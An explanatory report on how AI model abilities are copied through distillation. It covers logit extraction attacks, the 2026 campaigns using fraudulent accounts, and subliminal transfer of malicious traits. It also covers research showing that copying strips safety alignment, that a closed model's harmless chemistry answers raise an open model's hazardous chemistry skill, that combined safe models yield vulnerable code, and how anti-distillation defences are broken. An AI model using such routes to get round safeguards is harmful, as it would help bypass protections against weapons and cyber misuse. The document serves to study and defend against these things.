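OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Refusing queries that both set a logit bias and ask for log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker can still search for the bias at which a token just becomes the model's first choice, which takes 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Removing the bias option blocks the known ways of getting full logit vectors, but some customers use it legitimately, for example to keep certain words out of the text.

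Adding noise to the logits protects the weights better than it protects the model's width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the width was still clear when the noise was as large as the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing the logits with a watermark.

Finlayson and colleagues report that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Most commercial services now show no more than the score of the token the model picked and don't accept a logit bias. An outsider may still be able to estimate a model's width, depth and size from that, but can't collect the vectors needed to recover the output matrix.

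*What do your logits know?* (2026) found that when a service returns the top 20 scores, they can also reveal things about the input that the answer doesn't mention. This is mainly a privacy problem. Someone who wants the model's abilities would get more from distilling the text of its answers.

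## How much ability passes through a model's answers?

Every paying customer receives text that can transfer a lot of a model's ability. A much smaller public model trained on enough worked reasoning from a strong model can close most of the gap between them on hard maths contests, but less of it on tests that need broad knowledge. Training on answers alone usually helps far less. Anthropic says Chinese developers collected well over 100 million exchanges with its models in 2026, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the developers' own models gained.

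### Training on text and training on probabilities

To distil a model from text alone, a developer sends prompts to the teacher model, saves its answers and trains the student model to predict them token by token. The choice of prompts largely determines what the student learns, so the developer can target particular skills, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

The original form of distillation, from 2015, used the teacher's probabilities as well. Suppose the teacher gives the next token a 60% chance of being "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "horse", and happens to write "cat". If s is the probability that the student gives each word, the quantity that training tries to make small is

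text only: −log s(cat)

full probabilities: −[0.6 log s(cat) + 0.3 log s(dog) + 0.1 log s(horse)]

The first is smallest when the student puts all its probability on "cat", and the second is smallest when it copies the 60, 30 and 10 exactly. A student trained on text can still learn those proportions, because other answers will contain "dog" and "horse" in similar places, but it needs more examples.

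Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that outsiders can't use the second form of distillation on closed models, because it needs the model's output probabilities and the services don't return them. NVIDIA used this form to repair its halved Nemotron model, so the 94 billion tokens the repair took are probably a poor guide to what training on text alone can do.

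### From copied style to copied reasoning

The first careful test found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but not its factual accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT output. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On factual questions, however, the 13-billion-weight model got 15% right, down from 20% before the training, while ChatGPT got 31%. The raters had mistaken the models' confident, well-organized style for knowledge.

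In a less famous result from the same paper, the researchers collected ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in the test, and the student's score rose to 27%, closing 64% of the gap. Imitation failed to copy all of ChatGPT's abilities at once, but it worked fairly well for one narrow task, which is probably all that someone trying to steal a dangerous capability would need.

In January 2025, reasoning traces changed how much ability one model could pass to another. A trace is the long working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, including false starts and checks. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them with reasoning, and trained six open models on them without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage correct on the AIME maths contest and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets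 25%.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which then scored only 47.0 on AIME. Training the small model to copy a stronger model's reasoning worked better and took a fraction of the compute.

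*s1* (2025) then showed that this can be done with 1,000 examples. In a month's work at a university, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues picked difficult and varied questions, collected reasoning traces for them from a Google Gemini model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 8 to 15 correct answers out of 30. The Gemini model scored 18, so training closed 70% of the gap.

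With that same Qwen model as the baseline (26.7 on AIME, 49.0 on GPQA), DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student closed 86% of the gap to R1 in maths but 58% in science. The contrast is clearer in the smallest student, which beat GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3 but lost to it on GPQA by 33.8 to 49.9. Models seem to learn a way of working through problems from another model's text more easily than they learn a large store of knowledge.

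*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training on question-and-answer pairs with training on reasoning traces from commercial models. It uses Llama-3.2-3B, with school maths problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), and averages the results over three runs.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.75 | 12.09 |
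| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On GSM8K, nearly all the benefit came from the reasoning traces. On MATH, the traces added at most five points over answers alone, perhaps because the problems were too hard for such a small student model.

These gains look very large mainly because the starting scores are so low. Meta reports about 78% on GSM8K and 48% on MATH for its own instruction-tuned version of the same model, which anyone can download. None of the students recovered any of the gap when measured from that public baseline. The experiment is good evidence about which kind of text teaches best, but very weak evidence about how much a thief would gain.

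Some evidence also suggests that students copy more than the surface of a trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) studied "thought anchors", the sentences in a trace that matter most to the later reasoning. After distillation, a 3-billion-weight Llama more closely matched its teacher in which sentences it attended to.

### What limits the student

The student's size matters a lot, as DeepSeek's results show, and so does its pretraining. Qwen with 7 billion weights beat the slightly larger Llama on AIME, probably because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen that had already been trained heavily on maths. One thousand examples can't teach a model algebra, so *s1* must be partly a case of unlocking maths that Qwen had already learned. But Yue and colleagues found that distillation can also teach new skills.

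More examples don't always help much. When the *s1* team trained a model on all 59,000 questions they had collected, it solved 16 of the 30 AIME problems, one more than with the 1,000 they had selected. With 1,000 questions picked at random, it solved 11. With so few problems these differences are noisy, but choosing good questions seems to have mattered about as much as having 59 times as many.

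The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. A correct solution may skip steps that a small student can't fill in. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes to measure this by showing the student the first part of a correct trace and counting how often it finishes the problem. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that open developers have had trouble updating their methods to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better. If that's right, a developer that guards only its best model's reasoning may still expose an equally good teacher.

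Most leading developers now hide their models' raw reasoning and show customers a summary. *The Distillation Game* found that training another model on summaries transfers less ability than training it on full traces, but still transfers some, and that answers alone are generally the least useful. Hiding the reasoning hasn't been completely reliable. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

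Traces can also leak from wherever the developer or a customer stores them. At 10,000 tokens per trace, 1,000 traces take up about 50 megabytes and 800,000 take up about 40 gigabytes, both far smaller than the weights of a frontier model. Logs from a helpful-only model would be especially valuable because they contain no refusals.

The last limit is that another model's text can't replace reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a strong model's ability, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied traces therefore give a model little more than a useful start. Developers can get the same start by sampling many answers from their own model and training on the good ones.

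The essay may underrate how much that start helps with rare skills. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 4,000 tries. If it gets 32 tries at each problem, it will succeed at least once on only 0.8% of them, so reinforcement learning will have very few successes to reward. If training on copied traces raises the success rate to one in 50, the model will succeed at least once on 48% of the problems. Lambert, otherwise a sceptic, also thinks distillation is most useful when a developer moves into a new subject. None of the tests above covers a hazardous subject, though Kaunismaa and colleagues did measure distillation on chemistry tasks.

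### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of copying Claude through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for a business customer, so counting each account's traffic separately would reveal very little.

Anthropic attributed the largest share to MiniMax, which targeted coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says it caught this campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's requests targeted similar abilities, plus data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's much smaller campaign included having Claude grade answers, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning instead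 of text to imitate.

The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April.

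By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. The table compares the two accounts.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
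| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

Only some of the exchanges became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from resellers who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, and a developer can't recall transcripts that are already on sale by banning a copier's accounts.

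The Zhipu case is the most relevant to dangerous capability. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another leading US developer's AI. They had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then used Claude Opus 4.6, mainly for grading. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The timing is consistent with copying having helped, but computers can check the answers to hacking exercises, so Zhipu could also have improved its model through ordinary reinforcement learning.

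That month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six companies of distillation in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, the advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

### The replies and the sceptics

China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared in June. The article instead quoted a rebuttal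 from Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

Some US companies also objected to the tone. In July, the head of Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse distillation, a standard method, with unauthorized copying, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic is neutral. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, while Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on chip exports to China.

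Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, gives the most specific estimate of the effect. It puts the February totals for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data. It estimates that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

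The number alone doesn't justify that last judgement, because *s1* got a large improvement from 1,000 examples. A better reason is that DeepSeek's models could already reason well. The estimate is also out of date, because DeepSeek's July total was 80 times as large. Under the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But that assumption is very rough, because one long coding task can involve dozens of exchanges. The US agencies mention only "billions of tokens", which would be far less.

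The public evidence is thin, as the claims about Kimi K3 show. Caixin Global reports that the agencies allege Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect, and Anthropic's September report says the Moonshot requests it tracked went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July outside researchers were already pointing to the lack of evidence for copying.

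A developer can train a capable model without a rival's answers. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion weights, without distilling from other companies' models, and it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. The Zyphra essay expresses doubt that Microsoft removed every copied trace from its web data, because such traces are now all over the internet. Microsoft also has far more money and computing power than most copiers, and its result doesn't show how much time and money copying saves.

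Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The missing experiment is to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without, and compare the results. The accused companies are best placed to run it, but they have little reason to publish. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would cause a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent developers.

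This dispute is mostly about whether copying explains a whole industry's progress. The threat from one dangerous skill doesn't depend on the answer, because a developer could get most of that skill from copied text even if it got only a small part of its general ability that way.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Text can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Number lists from a model that fine-tuning had made malicious also passed on bad behaviour, and a model trained on them gave harmful or disturbing answers to about 10% of open-ended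 questions.

The effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights a small distance d away from that point. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each output. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, at learning rate η, moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

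d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input at all moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways.

A model with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is a small example of this. The teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and learning a task moves the teacher's weights to (1, 2). On the input (1, 1), the teacher then outputs 3 and the student outputs 0. One training step to reduce that difference, at a learning rate of 0.1, moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0.3). They are now closer to the teacher's weights, even though the input had nothing to do with the task.

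Abilities can pass this way as well as preferences. In another experiment, a small image classifier learned to recognize over half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating a teacher that shared its starting weights. The student trained only on images of random noise, and it imitated only extra outputs that had no connection with digits. However, it trained on the teacher's exact output numbers, which carry much more information than text.

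An outsider can't use this route to copy a frontier model that a company trained from scratch, because they don't have its starting weights. The route is available when the closed product is a fine-tuned public model, or when a developer trains one of its own models on another's answers. In those cases, the answers may still teach something dangerous even after every dangerous sentence is removed.

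### Do safeguards survive copying?

A student model does not get the teacher's account checks or output filters, but it could learn to refuse if its training data included examples of refusals. Someone who wants a capable student has good reason to leave those examples out, and Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to distilled models.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model with safety training, and used 25,000 of the answers to train an adapter for Llama 3 8B. The whole process cost about $12. On 50 prompts asking for dangerous medical help, Llama with the adapter gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama before the training.

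So the student was less safe than either of the models it came from, although its training data contained nothing harmful. Copying may not be the only cause. Fine-tuning on innocent text can weaken safeguards by itself, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues trained a protected model on Wikipedia, and Jahan and Sun's main comparison doesn't include a Llama trained on medical answers written by people. The teacher also had weak safeguards to begin with. As for ability, Llama 3 8B is newer than the teacher and may already have been better at medicine. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that safeguards were lost than that ability was stolen.

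The developer of a student model can add new safeguards afterwards. But if the developer then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can probably remove those safeguards, and the copied ability becomes part of the public baseline.

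## Can harmless answers from a guarded model build a harmful one?

Training an open model on a closed model's harmless chemistry answers can make its written answers about hazardous chemistry noticeably better. In the most direct measurement so far, Kaunismaa and colleagues closed 39% of the gap between the two models this way. They tested only eight tasks, and a laboratory trial with novices suggests that better written help doesn't always get people further in practice.

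### Training on a neighbouring field

A closed model's safeguards check requests and answers one at a time, so the model will answer a harmless question about ordinary chemistry. But ordinary and hazardous chemistry require many of the same skills, and a model that won't refuse hazardous requests can learn those skills by training on the answers. Open models are easy to alter in this way, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

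Kaunismaa and colleagues collected about 5,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, after screening out questions with any obvious link to weapons. They trained four open models on the answers, then gave each one eight hazardous chemistry tasks from an earlier study of safeguards. Claude did the same tasks with its safeguards bypassed, and its score set the top of the scale. They kept the task answers similar in length because graders tend to favour longer ones.

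The gains ranged from 24.7% of the gap, for a Llama with 8 billion weights, to 38.8%, for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The table shows the results of training the larger Llama on other material.

| Training material | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| The same textbooks, recast as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Claude's answers in more distant branches of chemistry | 7.4% and 11.2% |
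| Claude's answers in biology | 16.9% |
| Claude's harmless answers in the closest field | 33.7% |
| Claude's answers about other chemical weapons | 50.9% |

(The 33.7% comes from a separate run, with questions written in a different way from those behind the 38.8%.)

The textbooks contained more text than Claude's answers, so extra chemistry reading doesn't explain the gain. Training each open model on its own answers produced little or no gain, which rules out the training process as the cause. Copied style isn't the main cause, because Claude's answers in distant fields had much the same style and helped far less. The biology figure is probably too high, since one of the eight tasks turned out to be mainly about a biological weapon.

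The controls don't include training Llama on answers from a strong open model. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, and the researchers considered it good enough to write some of the reference answers for their grading. If R1's answers had improved Llama as much as Claude's did, the closed model would have added nothing to what was already public. School and undergraduate textbooks are also a weak stand-in for everything publicly known about chemistry. So the experiment shows that a better model's answers helped Llama, but not that those answers had to come from a closed model.

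### How good is the grading?

The simpler of the two grading methods counts technical keywords. It gave Llama a gain of 61.5%, but it is a poor measure because it caught only 10.5% of the realistic mistakes the researchers planted in good answers.

All the other percentages here come from their main method, which splits each task into three or four goals. A second AI model compares how well the tested answer and a set of reference answers meet each goal. The score averages the differences on a scale from 0 to 8, where 4 means the tested answer is as good as the references.

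Chemical weapons experts judged which answer in each of 120 pairs, drawn from four of the tasks, would be more useful to an attacker. The main method matched their choice 88% of the time. The keyword method matched it 75% of the time, barely better than the 72% from always picking the longer answer.

Agreement of 88% is good, but the experts ranked answers, which is easier than judging whether an answer would work. The main method also missed about half of the planted mistakes, and in chemistry one mistake can ruin the procedure.

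The scale also stops at Claude's performance, which was well below that of published procedures on a separate set of harmless tasks. On those tasks, expert-checked published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 2.6 and the untrained Llama 0.8. If the hazardous tasks followed the same pattern, recovering 38.8% of the gap between Llama and Claude would close less than a fifth of the gap between Llama and a published procedure.

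An average over the parts of an answer can also overstate how often the whole answer works. Suppose a procedure has ten independent steps. The open model gets each step right 80% of the time, the trained copy 90% and the closed model 98%. On single steps, the copy has recovered 56% of the gap between the open and closed models. But the three models complete all ten steps 11%, 35% and 82% of the time, so the copy has recovered only 34% of the gap on the full procedure.

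### Did Llama learn anything new?

Part of the gain seems to come from unlocking ability Llama already had. Putting 20 of Claude's answers in the prompt, without any training, recovered 17.5% of the gap. That is nearly half of the gain from training, though the settings differed slightly from the main experiment. Using 50 answers did no better. Twenty answers about unrelated substances can't hold much of the knowledge the tasks require, so they probably just showed Llama what a thorough answer looks like.

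The researchers also tested how often Llama gave the correct overall method for four of the tasks, using 40 answers to each. On one task, its success rate rose from 0% to 11% after training, which the researchers treat as evidence that harmless data can teach harmful facts. But 11% is only about four answers, and Llama may have been able to give the method before training. If it did so 3% of the time, it would still have about a 30% chance of failing all 40 times. On another task the rate fell from 23% to 0%, which is much less likely to be chance, and the other two rates barely changed. The evidence that Llama lost knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gained any. Still, when the researchers supplied the correct method in the prompt, the trained Llama generally used it at least as well as the untrained one, so its general chemistry skills may well have improved.

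*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained randomly initialized students on the outputs of models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic. The students also lacked the removed ability, and they relearned it much more slowly than the unlearned models did. The comparison is imperfect, because those teachers had lost the ability, while Claude only withholds it. But the result fits the idea that harmless answers help most when the student already knows something about the dangerous subject, as Llama presumably did after seeing plenty of chemistry in pretraining.

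### Better teachers and stricter filters

The same Llama improved with each newer teacher from Anthropic and OpenAI. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71.1% of the gap between the untrained Llama and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the gap to Opus were one and a half times as large, Llama would have recovered 47% of it.

If harm begins at a fixed level of capability, though, a student that reaches that level is dangerous however far it trails its teacher. Suppose an open model scores 30 on some test, real harm begins at 50, and training on a closed model's harmless answers always recovers 40% of the gap between the two models. A closed model that scores 50 produces a student that scores 38. When the developer releases a model that scores 90, the same method raises the same open model to 54, which is above the threshold.

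According to Kaunismaa and colleagues, about 1,000 answers were enough to produce a significant gain. Performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 answers, while on others it was still improving at 10,000. Even 10,000 answers would be hard to notice among the millions of exchanges in the copying campaigns of 2026.

Harmless answers recovered 33.7% of the gap and harmful ones 50.9%, so blocking every harmful answer cut the gain by about a third. This probably understates the safeguards' effect, because the harmful set left out the substances in the test, which a real attacker would have asked about first. Safeguards also stop people from asking the closed model the dangerous question directly, which would give them its full ability with no training.

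Stricter filtering provided essentially no protection in this case. The researchers tested a demonstration system from Anthropic with additional filters, which had held up well against thousands of hours of attempts to get around it. It refused 99.92% of their original questions even though they were harmless, which would make it nearly useless to a chemistry student. The researchers then found other harmless questions that it would answer. Training on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a comparable set from a similar model without the filters.

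There seems to be no published replication in another hazardous field. Kaunismaa and colleagues list as an open question whether the method works in fields that depend more on factual knowledge, such as biology. The models they tested are also old. Open models have long surpassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general tests, so training on its answers may no longer improve them much. The important question now is whether answers from the best closed models of late 2026 could increase Kimi K3.1 Pro's hazardous capabilities as Claude's did Llama's, and nobody has published an answer.

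### Using two models together

An outsider can also combine models without training anything. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into a hard but harmless part, which they gave to a closed model, and an easy but harmful part, which they gave to an open model. One experiment tested whether the models could write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The table gives the success rate over 300 cases. For each open model alone, it gives the result of the better of two methods.

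| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored zero because it refused. The paper highlights the second row, which has the biggest jump. But someone attempting this could have picked Mixtral, which scored 25.3% alone. The best pair roughly doubled that rate, while the highlighted pair's 13-fold increase started from a lower baseline. GPT-4 did the grading, so these are also scores for written answers.

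Someone who combines models needs the closed model for every new job, so its developer can hinder them by closing their account. Closing the account doesn't affect a model already trained on the closed model's harmless answers.

### From a good answer to a working result

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI help leads to success in the laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The others could use only the internet.

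Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

These participants had full access to the closed models themselves. If that doesn't help a novice finish the work, a student model that recovers 39% of the gap is unlikely to do so either. This argument is weakened by the trial's size, which was too small for such low success rates and gave it only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

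Models' mistakes caused some of the failures. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. Only 29 people with AI used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, which implied a success rate of 21% and made the practical work look like the main obstacle. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% is an upper limit. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

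AI helps novices far more on written biology tasks than it did in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that the models alone often did better than novices using them. Kaunismaa and colleagues' tasks are much closer to these written tasks than to the laboratory trial.

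The newest models still write plans that look better than they are. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning routine genetic work, GPT-6 Astra did best but passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Its failed plans typically seemed complete and well reasoned, with mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Given ten attempts, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once, but that is of limited use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. A trained chemist or biologist could tell more often, so a flawed student model may be most useful to people who already have much of the skill, a group that the trial with novices did not test.

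Lack of practical skill may not remain much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Laboratory robots may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, includes work with liquid-handling robots and suggests that developers could offer users tiered access to this ability.

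The next step would be to repeat the 2025 laboratory trial on harmless tasks, with one group using an open model and another using the same model after training on a closed model's answers. Nobody has yet published such a comparison. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing some leading written biology tests, and took four people more than a year (METR, 2026).

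## Can answers be made useless for training a copy?

Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training, look for people who collect answers to train a copy, or try to recognize a copy afterwards. No published method reliably stops a determined copier while leaving customers' answers as good as before. Tests of these defences are also hard to interpret, because in several of them the copier had little to gain even without a defence.

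A student trained on deliberately bad answers may end up worse than it started, but its developer can discard it and keep the version from before training. A defence can therefore, at best, hold the gap recovered at zero, and a student's score after training means little unless its earlier score is also known.

### Choosing words that teach badly

A model usually has several reasonable next tokens to choose from. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), introduced by Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, makes it favour the ones that would do a student most harm. The developer doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Each possible next token gets a score:

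score = log p(token) / τ + λ × harm(token)

Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ (the temperature) sets how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. "Harm" is how fast training on that token would raise the proxy's error on a chosen task, such as maths problems. The software turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way.

Trying out a training step for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the proxy and nudge its weights a small distance ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task. Then

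harm(token) ≈ [log q_worse(token) − log q(token)] / ε

where q and q_worse are the two proxies' probabilities. A token gets a boost if the worse proxy is more likely to write it. This takes only two extra runs of a small model per token.

Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, the temperature is 1, and λ × harm is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The second token's weight doubles, and its probability rises to 57%. If the teacher had given the first token 99%, the same boost would raise the second only from 1% to 2%. The defence therefore mostly changes the text where the teacher gives more than one token a substantial probability.

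In the main test, the teacher was a 7-billion-weight reasoning model and the student a 3-billion-weight Llama. Training on the teacher's answers left the student worse than it was before, even though the teacher still got 70% of GSM8K problems right. Raising the temperature alone had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

But 70% is a poor result for this teacher, which gets about 90% without the defence. Its customers would see about three times as many wrong answers, and some answers would be very strange. In one sample, the answer to a question about selling paintings began with the word "fiber" repeated many times and an apology for not being able to help with painting charges, followed by a correct solution. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes similar damage from DOGe, a defence that retrains the teacher and makes its reasoning change topic abruptly. Newer methods,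 such as the one in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), are designed to keep the text fluent.

### How much can the copier do?

The original test assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a defence's success is meaningless unless you specify how many queries the copier can make, how many different questions they have, and what the service's interface allows. They repeated the ADS test with the same models and the same 5,231 questions, but changed the number of queries and what the interface allowed.

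Simple cleaning of the collected text, with no extra queries, raised the student back above its untrained score at every defence setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Making twice as many queries as there were questions removed nearly all the effect of the three weakest settings.

The stronger settings make the teacher wrong more often, so even honest customers have to ask again more often, and a provider can't forbid that without losing them. When Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many queries as an honest customer would need to get correct answers, the student recovered almost completely.

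Some services let a customer write the first words of the model's answer. With that feature, the student gained about another five percentage points, and given enough queries it recovered almost fully at every setting. DeepSeek offers the feature, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider that adds a feature after testing a defence needs to test the defence again.

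Copiers can also keep training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained student models with half a billion weights on ADS-protected answers and then used reinforcement learning. Students trained on mildly protected answers ended up performing almost as well as one trained on ordinary answers.

This is weaker evidence against ADS than it sounds. In the same paper's main comparison, that student averaged 40.3% on three maths tests after reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% when it also copied the teacher first. Copying added only 1.3 points, so a defence had little gain to prevent.

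### Rewriting, shortening and hiding the answer

A provider can also let the model answer normally and change the text before sending it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting the reasoning so that people can still follow it but a model trained on it learns less. For example, the rewriting removes self-talk ("hmm", "wait"), which is of little use to a reader.

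In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine versions of simpler defences by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-weight one. The table shows five of the ten runs. I calculated the middle three figures in the last column from the losses Jiang reports.

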